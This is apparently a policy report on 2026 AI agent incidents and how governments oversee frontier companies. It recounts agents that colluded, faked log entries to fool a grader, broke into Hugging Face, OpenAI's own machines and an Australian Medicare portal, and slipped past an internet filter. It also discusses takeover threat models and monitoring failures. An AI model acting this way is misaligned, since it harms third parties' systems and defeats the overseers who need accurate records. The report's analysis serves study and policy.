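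The investigators were surprised by how much the agents cooperated. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained faked entries, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes METR found were small tests.

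In many cases, the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked described the attack as unethical or outside the task, but most of the agents went ahead anyway. One wrote that it should not harm a real company's systems, then carried on after another agent messaged it "GO". Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved with some caution.

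### How OpenAI missed it

The first message between agents dates from 12 May, during the training of new research models. In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July heavy activity by agents caused an outage in the system they used to communicate. OpenAI rebuilt the system, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests. The managers who dealt with the outage did not know what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

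OpenAI had programs that could read the agents' reasoning and report dangerous behaviour, but it was not running them on this test. OpenAI calculates that the programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Instead, it noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the attack there ended.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, although METR says the report notes any important omissions. To get through more than a thousand very long records, the researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR could not rule out that these agents had misled them.

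### Anthropic's three breaches

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

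Some of these breaches may have happened because the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Liron Shapira (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*, dismisses this explanation as an excuse. If it is correct, better separation of tests from the internet would solve most of the problem. But confusion cannot explain the Hugging Face attack, since some of the agents wrote that their target was a real company outside their task.

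### Do the incidents point towards a takeover?

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the most alarming interpretation in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to the version he published with Wiblin, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. Agents worked together, gained access to more and more computers, tried to falsify their records and finally took control of the machines running their own test. Unlike in a takeover attempt, the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

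Christiano argues that training models to get high scores teaches them to seek high scores, by cheating if necessary. Punishing the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also expects AI to speed up AI research soon, as it has sped up mathematics, although he concedes that AI research is messier and depends more on scarce computing power. This speedup could produce billions of agents that are better than people at hacking, persuasion and weapons design.

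Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He says this is a personal judgement, not based on a model or comparable past events. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, he gave a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year if development does not slow. That estimate covers only what AI could do, not whether it would try. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the July incident felt more than halfway to a takeover, according to the newsletter Platformer.

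Two writers in the American magazine Breakthrough Journal see much less to fear. They say they have no special expertise in AI but have spent years examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. They argue that training rewarded cheating that nobody caught, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power, a badly secured test environment and no standard safeguards. They compare such tests to test flights that push an aircraft to extremes to find out where it fails. They accept that AI is a powerful tool that criminals and governments could use to do terrible damage. But they find no clear evidence that released models with reasonable safeguards behave dangerously, and they think talk of AI acting on its own distracts from misuse by people.

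Both accounts hold that the agents learned to cheat because training rewarded it, but they differ on what will happen as models improve. OpenAI's follow-up partly supports the Breakthrough account. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack its systems.

The claim about released models is harder to defend. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it took part in the attack, though some of its safeguards were off. The Decoder reports that METR has recorded 44 incidents involving large AI companies' agents. Some agents went against their users' wishes, some escaped from tests and others made up results. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has collected hundreds of cases of worrying AI behaviour in everyday use. These counts do not show how serious the cases were, and many may have been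 trivial. AI agents have also intruded into an Australian government portal.

Christiano's case is weakest where it moves from cheating on a test to seizing power. The agents' reasoning about falsifying records was always about fooling the automated marker, never people. An agent that pursues only a high score has little reason to pursue anything once the test is over. But passwords, access and secrecy are useful for almost any goal, and some agents in July stopped working on their own tasks and collected them for the group. Christiano told reporters that the harms so far were "very small-scale", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. His argument depends on what happens when much more capable systems behave in the same way.

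### What evidence would separate the two readings

It would be useful for outsiders to repeat ExploitGym with all the safeguards on. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 agents, and a single agent started the message board that most of the others joined. If the remaining agents could still recruit others, ordinary safeguards would not be enough. If they gave up or stayed isolated, Breakthrough's argument would be much stronger.

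Researchers would also need to find out what caused the behaviour. If it came from mistakes in training one research model, OpenAI should be able to train it away, and models from other companies should rarely show it. Christiano's view predicts that similar behaviour will appear across companies, and that retrained models will cheat less when they expect to be checked and more when they don't. To test these predictions, outsiders would have to run the models and study the training data. METR is asking companies for this access, but did not have it in the July investigation. OpenAI's terms also excluded how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

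The most direct evidence would be how agents treat the people in charge of them. If agents hid from human investigators, resisted a shutdown or secretly kept running after a task had ended, that would supply much of what Christiano says was missing in July. METR found none of this in the records it examined, but those records stop on 13 July, before the agents took control of OpenAI's own computers. METR did not see the records of the following six days, which are probably the best evidence available on this question.

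A year without incidents would not settle the dispute either, because it could mean that companies had secured their systems or that agents had become better at falsifying their records. Platformer points out that successful falsification could make a future incident impossible to reconstruct. A quiet year would be more reassuring if companies kept their records on separate computers that the agents could not reach.

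## Who decides what is built and released?

In most countries, private companies decide which AI models to train, how to test them and when to sell them. A handful of companies make the most important decisions, because few others can afford the computing power. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back several models they considered dangerous, and they needed no public body's approval for what they withheld or later released. Scholars disagree about whether these companies now rival states or hold a power that states have left to them and could take back.

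### Who owns the computing power

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. The estimates are based on chip sales and miss some owners.

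The companies that build the best-known AI models often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Google's own models compete with Anthropic's. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent one whole data centre and part of another from Elon Musk's xAI for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A cloud company could slow a developer by refusing it capacity, but would lose one of its largest customers.

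Universities now produce very few of the leading AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models released in 2025, of which industry made 87 and academia one. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Epoch AI selects the notable models by hand, for reasons such as technical advance or frequent citation, so the exact share depends on its judgement. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models, which makes their claims harder for outsiders to check.

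### What the companies spend

Tom's Hardware reported in the spring that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment (capital expenditure) in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives their plans at two later dates as well as in January. The planned total rose sharply in the first half of the year and has hardly changed since.

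| Plans for 2026, in billions of dollars | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As of January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | over 140 (estimate) | over 640 |
| As of July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| As of October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

Amazon plans to spend nearly nine times the $24.9 billion that the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes for NASA. OpenAI, which is much smaller than Amazon, expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, twice NASA's proposed budget. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts American public spending on AI research outside defence at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, an amount Amazon will spend in less than six days.

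The spending gap is widest for the public bodies that test AI. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Amazon spends that much in about 24 minutes. The British counterpart, AISI, has about eight times CAISSI's budget.

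These comparisons exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Amazon's figure includes warehouses and much of the rest pays for computers that run other companies' software. A testing body doesn't need to match that spending, just as the FDA doesn't need to own drug factories. But the FDA has around $7 billion a year, nearly half of it from company fees, so CAISI is also tiny by the standards of other regulators.

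### Decisions that no public body had to approve

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public based on its own tests, and it chose which organisations could use the model. AISI also tested the model, but it has no power to block a release.

OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical", the highest level of danger in its own safety policy, for cyberattacks. On 1 September it confirmed the rating and said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Two days later it began to release a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. AISI had tested an earlier version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed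 an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI reported these results on 28 September, 25 days after the release began, and The Next Web covered them the same day in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

OpenAI also paused training twice. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. By then it had known for four weeks that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and within five days it announced a wider pause on training, testing and using its most capable models with software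 tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Other press reports linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its new safeguards, which it alone would judge.

The public learned of the third decision on 28 September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' summary, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and no authority had to confirm that the fault was gone.

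Some laws cover such decisions. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a general-purpose model off the European market. Neither law requires companies to get permission before releasing a model. The Trump administration arranged for officials to examine frontier models before release, but the scheme is voluntary and its tests are secret (Chesterman, 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect?*).

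The companies gave up income by holding these models back, so private control can produce restraint. But outsiders learn of a case only if the company chose caution and said so, or if somebody told a journalist. If a company saw a bad test result and released the model anyway, the public might never find out. The 2026 decisions therefore do not show how often the companies choose safety over sales.

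### Are the companies sovereign?

In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman argue that technology companies have become sovereign in the digital spaces they create, and that AI extends their power far beyond those spaces. Bremmer is a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and was running another AI company, Inflection, when they wrote the article.

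Bremmer and Suleyman argue that, outside China, a few companies decide what AI models can do, who may use them and for what purpose. These companies keep their methods secret, so only they understand most of what they are building. Governments could in theory catch up, but the European Union took a decade or more to regulate earlier digital platforms, and AI changes much faster. The United States and China will not slow it down, because each fears falling behind the other more than it fears the technology. Bremmer and Suleyman conclude that a handful of businesses will largely determine AI's course for at least a few years, whatever officials in Washington or Brussels do. They want those companies to attend international summits and sign the agreements, without receiving the full rights of states.

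This conclusion would have given Suleyman's own company a say in decisions. However, the article also says that developers should have to prove their systems safe, which would have been expensive for him. Its forecast has held up well, since companies did decide what to release in 2026. Calling them "sovereign" is a stronger claim. A state can tax people, arrest them and seize their property, while an AI company can usually do no more than close their account. The company's data centres are also on a state's land and depend on that state's electricity grid and courts.

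The word fits better where the state is weak. Segal suggests that companies could cut smaller countries off from data, compute or models during a dispute over tax or content rules. This is a hypothetical case, but a country without its own AI industry would have few ways to respond.

In a review of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, Chesterman accepts that private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. But he thinks states keep "formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs, and firms themselves". American limits on exports of advanced chips have restricted who can build frontier models. In January 2025 the Biden administration also restricted exports of the parameters of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to withdraw it, but kept controls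 on chips.

The two articles therefore describe much the same situation but explain it differently. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that governments are too slow, and if so, more political will may not help much. Chesterman argues that governments and companies hold different kinds of power and have little reason to use them for a common purpose. A crisis could change that quickly, and he notes that the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency each grew out of one. The export rule fits his explanation better, because one administration had a way to control the most advanced models and the next gave it up.

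The history of the East India Company, to which Chesterman compared the technology companies in his earlier essay, supports parts of both explanations. The British Parliament began to regulate the Company in 1773 but took over its territories only 85 years later, in 1858, after a huge rebellion in India. The state had the power to end the Company's rule, but did not use it fully until after that disaster.

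Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, question whether the power of one side has to come at the expense of the other. They give an example of each way in which companies and states affect each other:

- Russian agents used Meta's platforms to interfere in American elections, which weakened the American state's control over its own vote.
- The European Union weakens companies with rules on digital services, backed by fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover.
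- The Chinese company DeepSeek strengthens its government by censoring sensitive subjects, and its models already run in public services and surveillance systems.
- The Trump administration strengthened American companies by repealing safety rules and promoting Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

Singh and Reuel cannot measure how much power anyone gained or lost, and they admit that it's often unclear whether a company meant to weaken a state. Their example of Meta is mixed, because its platforms spread dissent in Russia but Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. Still, unlike the idea of a simple contest between companies and states, their account explains how American companies and the American government can both become more powerful while citizens have less say over either. The government lets companies decide on releases partly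 because it believes that strong AI companies make the country stronger against China.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how quickly such a partnership can break down. Anthropic wanted to stop the military from using its model Claude for lethal decisions or mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that can lose a firm its government business. At the time, Claude was still supporting American operations in Iran. Segal thinks the Pentagon was apparently trying to punish Anthropic and intimidate other companies.

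### How companies influence the rules

AI companies also help to decide what governments will require of them, most visibly by lobbying. In US federal disclosures for 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. OpenAI's spending was nearly seven times its 2023 figure. These sums are small next to the companies' other spending. At its 2026 rate, Meta invests as much in about an hour and a half as it spent on lobbying in all of 2024.

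Companies sometimes support regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026 and had already asked for more money for CAISSI. Chesterman complains that companies accept regulation in theory but oppose any specific proposal. OpenAI's record partly supports this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023 that a government agency should license powerful models. A year later the company opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of these models, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. The governor vetoed the bill, and Congress has still not passed a comprehensive law.

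Far more money went into the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants lighter rules and one national framework in place of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's AI safety law. Whether or not the campaign against him worked, it showed other legislators that they could be targeted for sponsoring a similar bill. Anthropic supported the other side, announcing in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a smaller group that favours stricter AI rules.

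Companies' expertise gives them a less visible kind of influence. Officials who cannot test a model themselves have to rely on its developer's description. CAISI is meant to reduce this dependence, but its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. It has also stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to the White House. In June a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A permanent centre could hire people for longer, though $10 million does not pay for many experts at the salaries AI companies offer.

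Companies also shape what independent researchers study. Myers West, in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, argues that for more than a decade companies have influenced which careers seem attractive, which work wins prestige at conferences and what counts as the leading edge. She worked at the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer and competition regulator, and now helps run the AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies. In 2025 OpenAI alone committed $50 million in grants, compute and model access to a group of 15 research institutions, five times CAISSI's annual budget. Even if such funding doesn't change anyone's findings, a university team that needs a company's model and computers will find it easier to study questions the company is willing to support.

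Public money could offset this, but Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that total federal funding for science is due to fall in 2027. The $5 billion promised for AI would help scientists use the technology, but not necessarily examine the companies that make it.

### Will the concentration last?

The top-ranked AI model changes often. On 7 September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 53 points. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Quartz reports that in March Anthropic's best model was 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one, and that the lead had switched back and forth since early 2025. Newer companies can also grow quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue, the yearly total implied by current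 sales, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

Owning most of the chips may also prove a burden. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* calculates that the five largest owners spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operations. In a November Bank of America survey of fund managers, 52 per cent expected at least one of these large cloud companies to announce a cut within six months. Investors have already punished weak results. Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value in a day after missing its forecasts, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Shareholders can therefore restrain these companies, but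 they do it to protect profits and could object to a safety pause as much as to wasteful spending on data centres.

Compute could still become more concentrated among the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, if they had 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years. However, supply may not grow fast enough to meet their demand. Anyone hoping to overtake them would also need large amounts of compute, much of it from the same five owners.

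More competition would not by itself give the public more control. If ten companies could build frontier models, each would have more reason to release early, and officials would have more companies to watch. Bremmer and Suleyman expected the AI revolution to take place outside government even if many small developers overtook the largest companies. Concentration at least leaves governments with few companies to inspect, most of them in the United States.

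## Why do governments learn late and act late?

Governments are late with AI because they know too little about what happens inside AI companies and because they need years to make new rules even when they know enough to act. A law requiring companies to report accidents would give governments more information but would not help them legislate faster, and legislating faster without better information would only lead them to make mistakes sooner. A break-in at an Australian government website in June 2026 illustrates the lack of information, and the slow history of the European Union's AI Act illustrates the delay in making rules.

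### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Smog and traffic deaths became obvious only after people had built towns around driving.

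Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this. He advised governments to assume they would be wrong and to prefer technologies and policies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply.

Rapid progress makes both halves of the dilemma worse. The period in which change is easy becomes very short. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its release in November 2022. Knowledge also goes out of date faster. When the results of the laboratory trial of AI help for biology novices appeared, companies were already replacing the models it had tested. Winter and Bullock add that a model may have abilities its developers don't know about at first.

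AI is easier to correct than cars in one respect, because a company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers overnight. Users may still resist, however. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people complained that it brought the model back within days. Those users had mostly lost a chatbot they liked, whereas a hospital that had reorganised its work around a model would have a much better reason to object.

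### Seven years for one law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their use, banning a few uses and imposing strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It had no rules for a model that can do all of these things and many others. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, while the European Parliament and national governments were still working on the text, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models.

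| Date | Stage of the AI Act | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments agree on a text | 32 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 40 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 52 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines | 64 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring | 80 |
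| August 2028 | Duties begin for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices | 88 |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them, mainly because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The central duties in the 2021 proposal will therefore begin between six and a half and seven and a half years after it.

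AI changed a great deal while the EU's AI Act went from proposal to entry into force, which took 40 months. AISI and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that the time horizon of the best models doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double ten times in 40 months, a roughly thousandfold increase. If the best models could handle one-hour tasks when the Commission proposed a law, those available when it entered into force could handle tasks of about half a working year.

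This calculation relies on a trend that METR can no longer measure reliably, because its current tasks give dependable results only up to about 16 hours. The trend was also slower while the EU was negotiating. At the seven-month doubling time that METR found for the years from 2019, the increase over 40 months is about fiftyfold. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, but at either rate a law drafted for one generation of AI will apply to a very different one.

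Some of the delay has a good purpose. Caputo attributes the slowness of American agencies to what he calls the capability-accountability trap. Governments need experts to manage complicated technology, but judges, legislators and citizens struggle to follow the experts' reasoning, so they demand records, public consultations and written justifications. Each demand is reasonable, but together they slow agencies down. The Supreme Court has responded by moving power to institutions that people can more easily hold responsible. In 2024 it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law, and in June 2026 it allowed the president to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Caputo agrees that accountability has suffered, but thinks the Court is weakening expert government just when advanced AI requires more of it.

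Governments act much faster when they already have the legal powers they need. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, made changes and restored it about a month later.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), OpenAI was testing an internal model by having an AI agent research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages the government gave to parliament, the agent failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute, then tried a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The site refused some of its requests, but the agent found that it could send commands to the server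 through the public reporting page without a password. It used them to read internal program files and settings and to create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Nobody noticed the Medicare break-in at the time. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began to search the records of billions of test and training runs for other misbehaviour, and by 12 August its security team had written up the break-in. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. Press reports said 84 days because they mixed American and Australian dates.

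The email went to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. They opened it about 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. A minister's adviser had asked whether the institute knew, and suggested informing it "as we will get asked when they were advised".

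The news reached the prime minister's office 92 days after the break-in. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know about the break-in. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia, and the news spent the last nine days within the Australian government before reaching the prime minister's office. A strict duty to report would have removed most of the 29 days. To learn of the break-in sooner, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents while they worked.

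OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded to a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have warned those affected much sooner, even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that without the email Australia "might not have" discovered the break-in. This seems more serious than the delay, because it means the government's knowledge depended entirely on the company's search and its decision to write.

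The search was difficult. OpenAI was using AI models to go through 50 petabytes of records, which took about 7,000 specialised chips and cost more than $500,000 a day. It had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. Its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, some of it not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers had earlier described the contact with three sites other than Medicare as normal. Economists call it information asymmetry when a company knows much more than its regulator, but in this case the company also did not know enough about its own agents.

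The incident did little harm and is weak evidence of how dangerous AI agents are. The site was old and held no personal data, and Kwon called the attack "not super-sophisticated". A better-protected system might have blocked it or raised an alarm. But Australian government systems failed to detect even this simple attack, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, asked investigators to find out why.

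Within days of his announcement, the Associated Press reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer. Probing a site is less serious than breaking into it, but here too the public learned of the activity from the company responsible.

In another case, the government learned of an incident from journalists. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company acknowledged there was no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour during training, testing and use.

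### What companies have to report

OpenAI had no clear legal duty to tell Australia about the break-in. *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that reporting such incidents is currently voluntary. Australia requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information, but OpenAI found no sign that the agent had taken any. Officials wrote in a briefing for the responsible minister that the incident had no regulatory implications.

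Services Australia had already run into this gap with ordinary hackers. When criminals steal Medicare numbers from a private company, the agency cannot force that company to share information about the theft. A federal audit cited in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that, after learning of its own breaches, the agency took 50 days or more to report 71 per cent of them to the privacy regulator. OpenAI's 29 days were fairly quick by comparison, and a legal duty to report does not guarantee prompt reporting.

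On 16 September, six days after its email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases. The Medicare break-in was apparently not among them. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* explains that the framework puts cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track". Some delay in telling the public is justified, because publishing a flaw before the victim has repaired it invites other attackers, but this is no reason to delay telling the victim.

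California and the EU have gone further than Australia. California's reporting law, SB 53, gives frontier developers 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm.

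These deadlines are much shorter than 29 days, but they start only when a company discovers an incident, and they apply only to severe ones. California's definition covers loss of control that injures or kills someone, harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely. The Medicare break-in would probably not have met this definition, and any report would have gone to California's government rather than Australia's.

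Small failures are useful warnings to regulators. Pilots in the United States can report near misses confidentially to NASA, and those who do usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional mistake. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar reporting system for harm that AI models do after release. Australia's review of the Medicare incident proposed protections for companies that report near misses, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government's announcement included no limit on how officials may use the reports. Several Australian experts wanted the state to prosecute OpenAI over a break-in that the company itself had reported. Prosecution might deter carelessness, but it would also give other companies a reason not to report incidents.

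### Models that never leave the company

Regulators usually hear about a dangerous product from people who buy it, are hurt by it or compete with it. A model that a company uses only internally has no customers, and competitors cannot examine it. The two best-documented incidents of 2026 involved such models. The Medicare agent ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack mainly to a research model that only its own staff could use.

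Many rules begin to apply when a model is sold. The EU's duties for general-purpose models generally start when a company puts a model on the European market, so they do not cover a research model that stays in the laboratory. California's law goes further by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This at least obliges developers to consider those risks, but the state sees their conclusions rather than the evidence and has little expertise to check them.

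Companies have good reasons to keep their best models to themselves for a while: they need time to test them, and a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner if rivals cannot use it. Outsiders may then see only what the model has produced, as they did with OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts. If companies keep increasing their use of AI for research, governments will know least about the most capable models.

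Employees may be the best source of information about these models. They exposed the German wiki incident, though they told journalists rather than an authority. Winter and Bullock criticise SB 53 for protecting only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. An engineer who happened to notice a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a violation of a law. A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also cover reports of serious dangers that break no law.

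### What state testing bodies can do

Governments can also test AI systems themselves, through bodies such as Britain's AISI and its much smaller American counterpart, CAISI. AISI had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, and two successive British governments have judged it partly by how many researchers it hires from frontier companies. CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for about 40 specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads, if it spent the money on nothing else.

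Both bodies test models under voluntary agreements with the companies, often before release, but no law allows them to demand a model, search a company's records or stop a release. Australia's government has pledged A$29.9 million for its AI Safety Institute, according to Canberra Daily, but the institute has no such powers yet either.

Even a small body with good access can find problems that a company has missed. In July 2025 CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf, and continued testing it after its release. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent and impersonate its user on other websites. CAISI's trial attack worked about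 half the time. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and described the work publicly.

The case is good evidence that government testers can add something to a company's own checks, but poor evidence of how testing would work in a dispute, because OpenAI had invited the testers and lost little by publishing what they found. Testing a model is also different from monitoring a company. AISI can measure how well a model attacks a simulated network, but it cannot see the billions of runs in which OpenAI eventually found the Medicare break-in. To see them, a public body would need both the right to inspect records and AI systems of its own to read them.

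### Preparing before the evidence is conclusive

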